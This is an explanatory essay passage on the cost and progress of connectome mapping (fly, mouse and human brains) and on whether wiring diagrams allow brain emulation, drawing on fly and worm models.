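In 2017, Xu and colleagues expected human labor to be the main constraint. They wrote that tracing and proofreading could take 100 to 1,000 times as many person-years as imaging took machine-years. At that ratio, the male CNS connectome, which took 7.6 machine-years to image, would have taken 760 to 7,600 person-years. Its makers estimate that proofreading took 44 person-years, about six times the number of machine-years.

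However, the forecast was for a more complete map. The 2017 paper describes a dense reconstruction as one with more than 90% of synaptic contacts assigned to neurons. In the male CNS connectome, proofread neurons account for 94% of the transmitting sites but only 42% of the receiving sites, and 40.1% of connections have both ends assigned. Attaching the remaining twigs would be slow, but even if it took ten times as much effort as everything so far, the total would still be below the low end of the forecast range.

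At 2,000 working hours per year, 44 person-years for 166,691 neurons is about 32 minutes per neuron. The same calculation for the hemibrain gives about four hours per neuron. Some of the difference could be because the male count includes sensory axons, whose cell bodies lie outside the central nervous system, and many repeated cells in the optic lobes, which are probably easier to check.

The improvement is nearly the same when measured in connections instead of neurons. The hemibrain project produced about 200 connections with both ends assigned per hour of proofreading, and the male CNS project produced about 1,400. The newer map is also more complete, with both ends assigned for 40% of detected connections, compared with a little under a third in the hemibrain. The sevenfold gain therefore doesn't seem to result from a lower standard.

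Earlier work was slower still. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the first 120 neurons traced in the images later used for FlyWire took 11.2 person-hours each.

Mouse neurons will cost more because they are larger and have more branches. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who led the work on the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, says that proofreading one can take 40 hours or more. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British health-research charity, estimates that a whole mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years. The two figures are far apart. For 70 million neurons, the number Schons gives for a mouse, Wellcome's total works out at just under three hours each:

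| Time per mouse neuron | Total for 70 million neurons |
|---|---|
| 32 minutes (rate of the male CNS connectome) | 18,500 person-years |
| Just under 3 hours (implied by Wellcome) | 100,000 person-years |
| 40 hours (Schons) | 1.4 million person-years |

All three assume that people keep correcting neurons much as they do now. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, is the most developed attempt to change that. It uses a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to score whether joining two fragments would produce a realistic neuron, and rejects implausible joins that a person would otherwise have to catch. Schons says this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold and lets a person proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years. Dividing Wellcome's estimate by 80 gives 1,250.

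Either number would make a mouse connectome affordable for a large programme, but both extrapolate from small volumes to a whole brain. The software has many more chances to make a mistake on an axon that crosses several millimetres than on one that soon leaves the edge of a sample. Zanichelli and colleagues claim only that recent software makes exhaustive reconstruction economically feasible for volumes on the scale of a cubic millimetre. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain reported that adding synthetic neurons to PATHFINDER's training data had made it faster and more accurate, but they also wrote that mapping a fly brain still takes years of human effort.

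E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its PRISM method makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which antibodies stain in different colours. Software can use this combination as a barcode to match two pieces of a neuron across a gap where the tracing has failed. The colours only show up under a light microscope, so the method can't help with FIB-SEM's greyscale images.

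### Faster microscopes

Serial-section TEM is one alternative. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock's laboratory, then at Janelia, took the 21 million images behind FlyWire. The MICrONS volume is 12 times as large as the male CNS volume and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. People have proofread only a small fraction of those neurons, so the MICrONS connectome is not yet as complete as the fly maps.

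A multibeam scanning electron microscope scans many points of a section at once, which removes the main reason scanning is slow. UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, a grant summary from Britain's public research funder, describes plans to buy the country's first multibeam microscope to collect data "orders of magnitude faster". A multibeam instrument also imaged the largest human sample, about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. Proofreaders have fully corrected 104 neurons among the roughly 16,000 cells identified in that sample.

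Multibeam machines normally image cut sections, so the thickness of the sections limits their depth resolution. Some researchers hope to avoid this limit by cutting thicker sections and using a broad ion beam, or a beam of gas clusters, to wear down the whole surface of many sections between images. This would keep FIB-SEM's thin layers without the need to steer a narrow beam across each block.

In expansion microscopy, technicians infuse the tissue with a gel that swells in water, which moves its parts far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best versions resolve about 20 nanometres within the image plane, which is enough to trace all the neurites in a sample of mouse cortex. Other versions have imaged entire mouse brains orders of magnitude faster than electron microscopes can, but at lower resolution. Nobody has yet combined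 that speed with the detail needed for tracing. X-ray microscopes can image thick tissue and so need fewer cuts, but so far they have resolved synapses only under specialised laboratory conditions.

| Method | Resolution | Speed | Largest volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced FIB-SEM | 8 nm voxels, isotropic | 0.011 mm³ per machine-year at fly settings | 0.082 mm³ (male fly CNS) |
| Serial-section TEM | About 4 nm in plane, 40 nm in depth | Faster, because it records all pixels at once | 1 mm³ (mouse cortex) |
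| Multibeam SEM | Fine in plane, limited in depth by section thickness | Orders of magnitude faster than one beam | About 1 mm³ (human cortex) |
| Expansion microscopy | About 20 nm in plane at best | Orders of magnitude faster than electron microscopy, at lower resolution | Whole mouse brain, at lower resolution |
| X-ray microscopy | Under 40 nm at best | Potentially fast, with few cuts | Whole brains, showing cells but not synapses |

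Wellcome's plan, as Schons summarises it, would use 20 electron microscopes to image a whole mouse brain in about five years. That requires a speed of 5 cubic millimetres per machine-year, more than 450 times the rate of the male CNS project and 40 times the rate that Xu and colleagues projected for mouse tissue.

Enhanced FIB-SEM could still help such a project by providing a check on the faster methods. Xu and colleagues suggested using its maps as a standard for measuring how many connections a TEM map misses. A few small blocks of mouse brain would be enough for that.

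### What a mouse connectome might cost

According to Schons, Wellcome's 2023 report estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. E11 Bio (2024) adapts these estimates and adds $400 million a year for two years to align and segment the images. It says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of a connectome, but its figures for the mouse imply 86–95%.

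Schons's newer estimate is about $100 million and five years, using expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" and that of further ones in the tens of millions. Both estimates depend on proofreading becoming almost fully automatic, and the first also depends on combining methods that no one has yet used together on a whole brain. Wellcome's figure has the opposite weakness, since it assumes proofreading stays largely manual.

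We can't tell from past prices which is closer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards about $1 by 2030. At $1 each, mapping a mouse's neurons would cost about $70 million. But the completed projects behind this trend mapped worms, flies and young zebrafish, whose neurons are much smaller than a mouse's. Schons puts the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000, or about $70 billion for a whole mouse brain.

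Current projects aim to map part of a mouse brain first. The US National Institutes of Health launched a programme called CONNECTS in 2023. Schons says it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Google announced its own part in mapping a mouse brain that September, in Januszewski's *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain* (2023). Three years later, Januszewski and Jain still described the work as mapping part of the brain. Wellcome recommends aiming for a whole mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years of 2023, or between 2033 and 2038.

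Januszewski and Jain say that mapping a human brain is not yet possible. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that proofreaders spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the human cortex sample. It estimates that proofreading a whole brain at that rate would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years.

Schons again assumes that software will do nearly all of this work, and estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion by multiplying the mouse figure by 1,000. That multiplier is probably too low, because a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but roughly 2,800 times the volume, and imaging and storage costs grow with volume.

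## Does a wiring diagram make it possible to emulate a brain?

A wiring diagram, or connectome, is not enough by itself to emulate a brain. It shows which neurons can signal to which, but an emulation also has to compute what each signal does when it arrives. Much of the information needed for that is missing from electron microscope images. Researchers have filled the gaps by making assumptions or training the models, and the resulting fly models make many correct predictions about simple behaviours. Researchers disagree about whether this approach can lead to a full emulation.

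Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation. A simulation only has to reproduce the brain's outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

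### What the hemibrain leaves out

A synapse can be excitatory, making the receiving neuron more likely to fire, or inhibitory, making it less likely. Scheffer and colleagues found no obvious sign of which is which in the hemibrain images. For later maps, researchers inferred this from the neurotransmitter, the chemical that the synapse releases, which software can predict from the synapse's appearance. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* includes such predictions for the male fly. These predictions don't always show whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory, because one common neurotransmitter, glutamate, can excite some fly neurons and inhibit others.

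The images also don't show how a neuron responds electrically. Some fly neurons fire spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses, while others release neurotransmitter in proportion to their voltage. A few switch between the two, and no visible feature distinguishes these types of neuron.

Gap junctions, which let current pass directly between neurons, are hard to detect by FIB-SEM and can't be seen at the hemibrain's resolution. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave, for example when an animal is hungry, and the hemibrain doesn't measure how far they spread. The map also captures a single moment, so it can't show how experience would have changed the synapses.

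| Needed for an emulation | In the hemibrain | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Yes, with errors and gaps | More complete later maps |
| Strength of each synapse | Approximated by synapse count | Fitting a model to activity or behaviour |
| Excitatory or inhibitory | No | Neurotransmitter predicted from images |
| Electrical properties | Shape only | Electrode recordings from a few cell types |
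| Gap junctions | No | Protein labels, gene activity |
| Neuromodulation | No | Some of the neurons involved, predicted from images |
| Learning rules | No | Experiments on living animals |

### How a signal spreads through one neuron

Scheffer and colleagues tested how much they could learn from a neuron's shape alone. They modelled an EPG neuron, which branches in brain regions called the ellipsoid body, the protocerebral bridge and the gall. They divided its traced shape into short cones and calculated three properties for each. Axial resistance opposes current flowing along the branch, and membrane resistance opposes current leaking out through its wall. Capacitance is the membrane's ability to store charge, which slows changes in voltage. The model was passive, meaning it could not fire spikes.

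The team then simulated a one-millisecond input at a receiving site and calculated the time and height of the voltage peak at each of the neuron's T-bars. In the region containing that site, the signal arrived quickly and its size varied from place to place. In the other two regions, it arrived a few milliseconds later and was much weaker, but nearly the same at every T-bar.

So a small table can replace most of the detail. Describing all the delays with one number gave an error of 0.446 milliseconds. A 3 × 3 table, with a row for each input region and a column for each output region, cut the error to 0.045 milliseconds. The error in the signal's size fell from 0.168 to 0.021 millivolts. An emulation might therefore need only a few numbers per neuron instead of a model of every branch.

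These errors measure how well the table matches the detailed model, though, and not how well either matches a living neuron. The absolute delays depend on resistances that the images don't show. Published values for fly neurons range from 0.4 to 4.0 ohm-metres for axial resistance and from 0.20 to 2.64 ohm-square metres for membrane resistance. The second range matters because a patch of membrane responds to input over a characteristic time, τ, given by

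τ = membrane resistance × capacitance

At the team's assumed capacitance of 0.01 farads per square metre, τ could be anywhere from 2 to 26 milliseconds. The separation between regions held for every combination of resistances they tried, so the connectome seems to give the pattern of delays reliably, but determining the delays in milliseconds requires electrical recordings.

### A model of the whole fly brain

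Early attempts to simulate a fly brain had to guess the wiring as well. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* predicted connections from a database of neuron images, which gave a network of 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, could instead use FlyWire's connectome, with 127,400 neurons. Their model is a leaky integrate-and-fire network, one of the simplest kinds that produce spikes. Each neuron is a single point with a voltage *v*, which follows

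dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / τ

Here v₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, τ is 20 milliseconds, and *g* is the input from other neurons, which fades over about 5 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, *g* in each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per excitatory synapse or falls by the same amount per inhibitory synapse. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and resets. Because the input fades before the voltage fully responds, one excitatory synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts. About 160 of them would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

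The team fitted only the 0.275 figure. They chose it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the feeding tube), at about 80% of its maximum rate. The other electrical values came from earlier studies and were the same for every neuron.

The wiring mattered. Sugar input activated MN9 in every run with the real connectome, but in only 1 of 100 runs when the team shuffled the connection strengths.

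They then tested the model on living flies, using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. The model predicted that 11 of 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region would activate MN9, and activating 10 of those 11 made flies extend the proboscis. It predicted that the other 95 types would have no effect, but 4 of them had one. The predictions were 95% correct, but always predicting "no effect" would have been 87% correct, because only 14 types had any effect. It is more informative that the model identified 10 of those 14 with one false positive.

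Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were right, or 84% without this screen. Some of the predictions were new. For example, the model predicted that a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies to low salt would suppress feeding, but not enough to override the response to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both points. It also correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would fail to activate a grooming neuron despite having 78 synapses onto it, while another group with 103 would succeed. This suggests that the model's predictions depended on more than the direct connections.

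The model's failures stem from information the connectome lacks. No neuron in the model fires without input, so inhibiting a quiet neuron has no effect. This may be why the model missed the role of Phantom, a cell type that seems to trigger feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron. It also missed the role of Usnea, a cell type that seems to work through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model omits.

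The model's results also depend on its assumptions about neurotransmitters. The team treated glutamate as inhibitory. When they made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-positive rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. Changing the fitted synaptic strength by 30% had less effect, and accuracy stayed at 85% or above.

### Training a model to see motion

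Another way to fill in missing values is to train the model on a task that the real circuit performs. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for motion vision. They combined two Janelia FIB-SEM datasets, including the seven-column medulla map, and repeated the local wiring across the visual field. The resulting model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

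The team took the connections and their relative strengths from the connectome, and the signs from data on neurotransmitters and receptors. That left 734 unknown values: a resting voltage and response time for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, there would have been well over a million. The team set the 734 values by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from fly neurons.

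They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. They also identified T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors, and their inputs as insensitive to direction. These results required both training and detailed wiring. Networks with the right wiring but random values predicted light and dark preferences well but direction poorly. Networks trained with the connections but not the synapse counts identified which cells detect direction, but not which direction each one prefers. Synapse counts therefore carry information about function, even if they measure connection strength imperfectly.

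Among the 50 versions, however, the same wiring and task produced three different solutions. A T4 subtype that responds to upward motion in real flies preferred upward motion in some versions, downward motion in others, and no direction in the rest. The correct group had the lowest average task error, but the margins were small (5.297, against 5.316 and 5.357 for the others). Task performance would therefore be a risky way to choose between solutions for a circuit that nobody had recorded from. Here, a single measurement would have been enough to identify the right solution, because the versions with the correct T4 preference also had the correct responses in two of its main inputs.

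### A simulated fly with a body

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom when dust builds up on it, and then eats. The company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts touch and taste into activity in the matching sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and uses a few of its outputs to steer the body. Two neurons control turning, one sets forward speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain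 to the nerve cord.

The team chose by hand how strongly each output affects the body. Controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking. The virtual fly also contains Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but the company calls the model's activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

Eon's fly is mostly a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition. It has enough neurons to count as a whole brain, and the path from sugar to the feeding neuron runs through mapped connections. But trained software replaces the nerve cord, so the legs move for different reasons than a real fly's do. The model also largely lacks learning and neuromodulation, which puts it at the "pure simulation" end of their scale on both. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model, also worked on Eon's fly and co-wrote the report that contains this definition.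 Eon Systems says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

Newer maps could replace some of the hand-chosen parts. The male CNS connectome follows neurons from the brain through the neck to the motor neurons in the nerve cord, and Eon lists adding the nerve cord as a next step. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a June 2026 map that also traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. Someone would still have to measure how firing rate affects muscle force.

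### Does structure constrain function enough?

Optimists think wiring narrows the possibilities enough for researchers to infer or learn the rest. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the fly's wiring to predict that six cell types in the optic lobe detect the orientation of what the fly sees, as part of a circuit for recognising shapes. Experiments can now test this prediction.

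Lappalainen and colleagues suggest that such inferences might work because each neuron in a real brain connects to only a small fraction of the others, which leaves fewer ways to perform a task. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, by giving a new network the same connections as an original and training it on the same task. The activity of matching neurons had a correlation of 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. When the new network also received rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density. However, these were small feedforward networks with a known task, and nobody can specify a whole brain's task as precisely.

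Sceptics reply that many different models fit the same wiring. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, describe realistic networks of spiking neurons as "necessarily underconstrained", even with the best available connectivity data. The fly connectome already has conflicting interpretations. Its short paths between neurons could mean that signals spread easily across the whole brain, but *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* modelled neural activity and found small groups of neurons, where stimulating one group has little effect on the others. The paper concludes that only experiments that disturb real neurons can show how far signals spread.

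### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The sceptics' best-known example is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, including about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, a type of connection missing from the hemibrain connectome. No model yet reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour.

Optimists reply that for most of that time, researchers had little besides the wiring. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, optogenetics was first used in the worm only in 2005, and the worm's constant bending made it hard to follow individual neurons in recordings. OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that began around 2011, had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage, and had to use values from other species for others. The worm may also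 be unusually hard to emulate, because many of its neurons don't spike and it relies heavily on signals that travel outside synapses.

But better tools have since given the sceptics stronger evidence. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took different routes from those the anatomy predicted, partly because of neuropeptides released outside synapses. Shiu and colleagues cite this result as a reason to expect their own model to fail in circuits with a lot of this signalling. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no worm simulation includes neuropeptides.

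Recent models have still made progress. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, connects 136 detailed neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements feed back into the neurons. The simulated worm follows a chemical trail with a realistic zigzag. Its developers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. Because of this adjustment, the model shows that the wiring is compatible with the behaviour but doesn't show that the wiring predicts it. It also includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, so it is far from a whole-brain model.

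Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without using the wiring diagram. The networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to about two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms, which suggests that activity data alone are an inefficient substitute for knowing the mechanism.

The worm is good evidence that wiring alone isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that wiring combined with thorough recordings would fail, because nobody has collected those recordings yet. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed collecting them by systematically disturbing every neuron and measuring how it turns inputs into outputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. If a model built on such data still failed, the case against emulating larger brains would be much stronger.

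### What would have to come next

The target of 2033 to 2038 for a mouse connectome covers only the wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect measurements of activity to lag behind. Researchers can now record about a hundred times as much neural activity at once as they could when Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap, but no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. In mice, the record is around a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and these recordings are too slow to capture every spike.

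A living brain can't stay under a microscope for years as dead tissue can, so the authors expect single-neuron recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose instead to collect wiring, molecular data and activity from the same individual worms, fish and flies, learn the rules by which structure determines function, and apply them to a mouse connectome. Datasets that combine wiring and activity from one animal are still very rare. Activity recordings can't be added to the hemibrain, because milling destroyed the brain.

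Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about 0.1 petaflops (10¹⁴ calculations per second) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single high-end graphics processor can calculate that fast but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the simulation would need four to seven processors just to fit in memory. The processors would also have to exchange signals quickly enough, but the researchers give no estimate for that because it depends on an accurate connectome.
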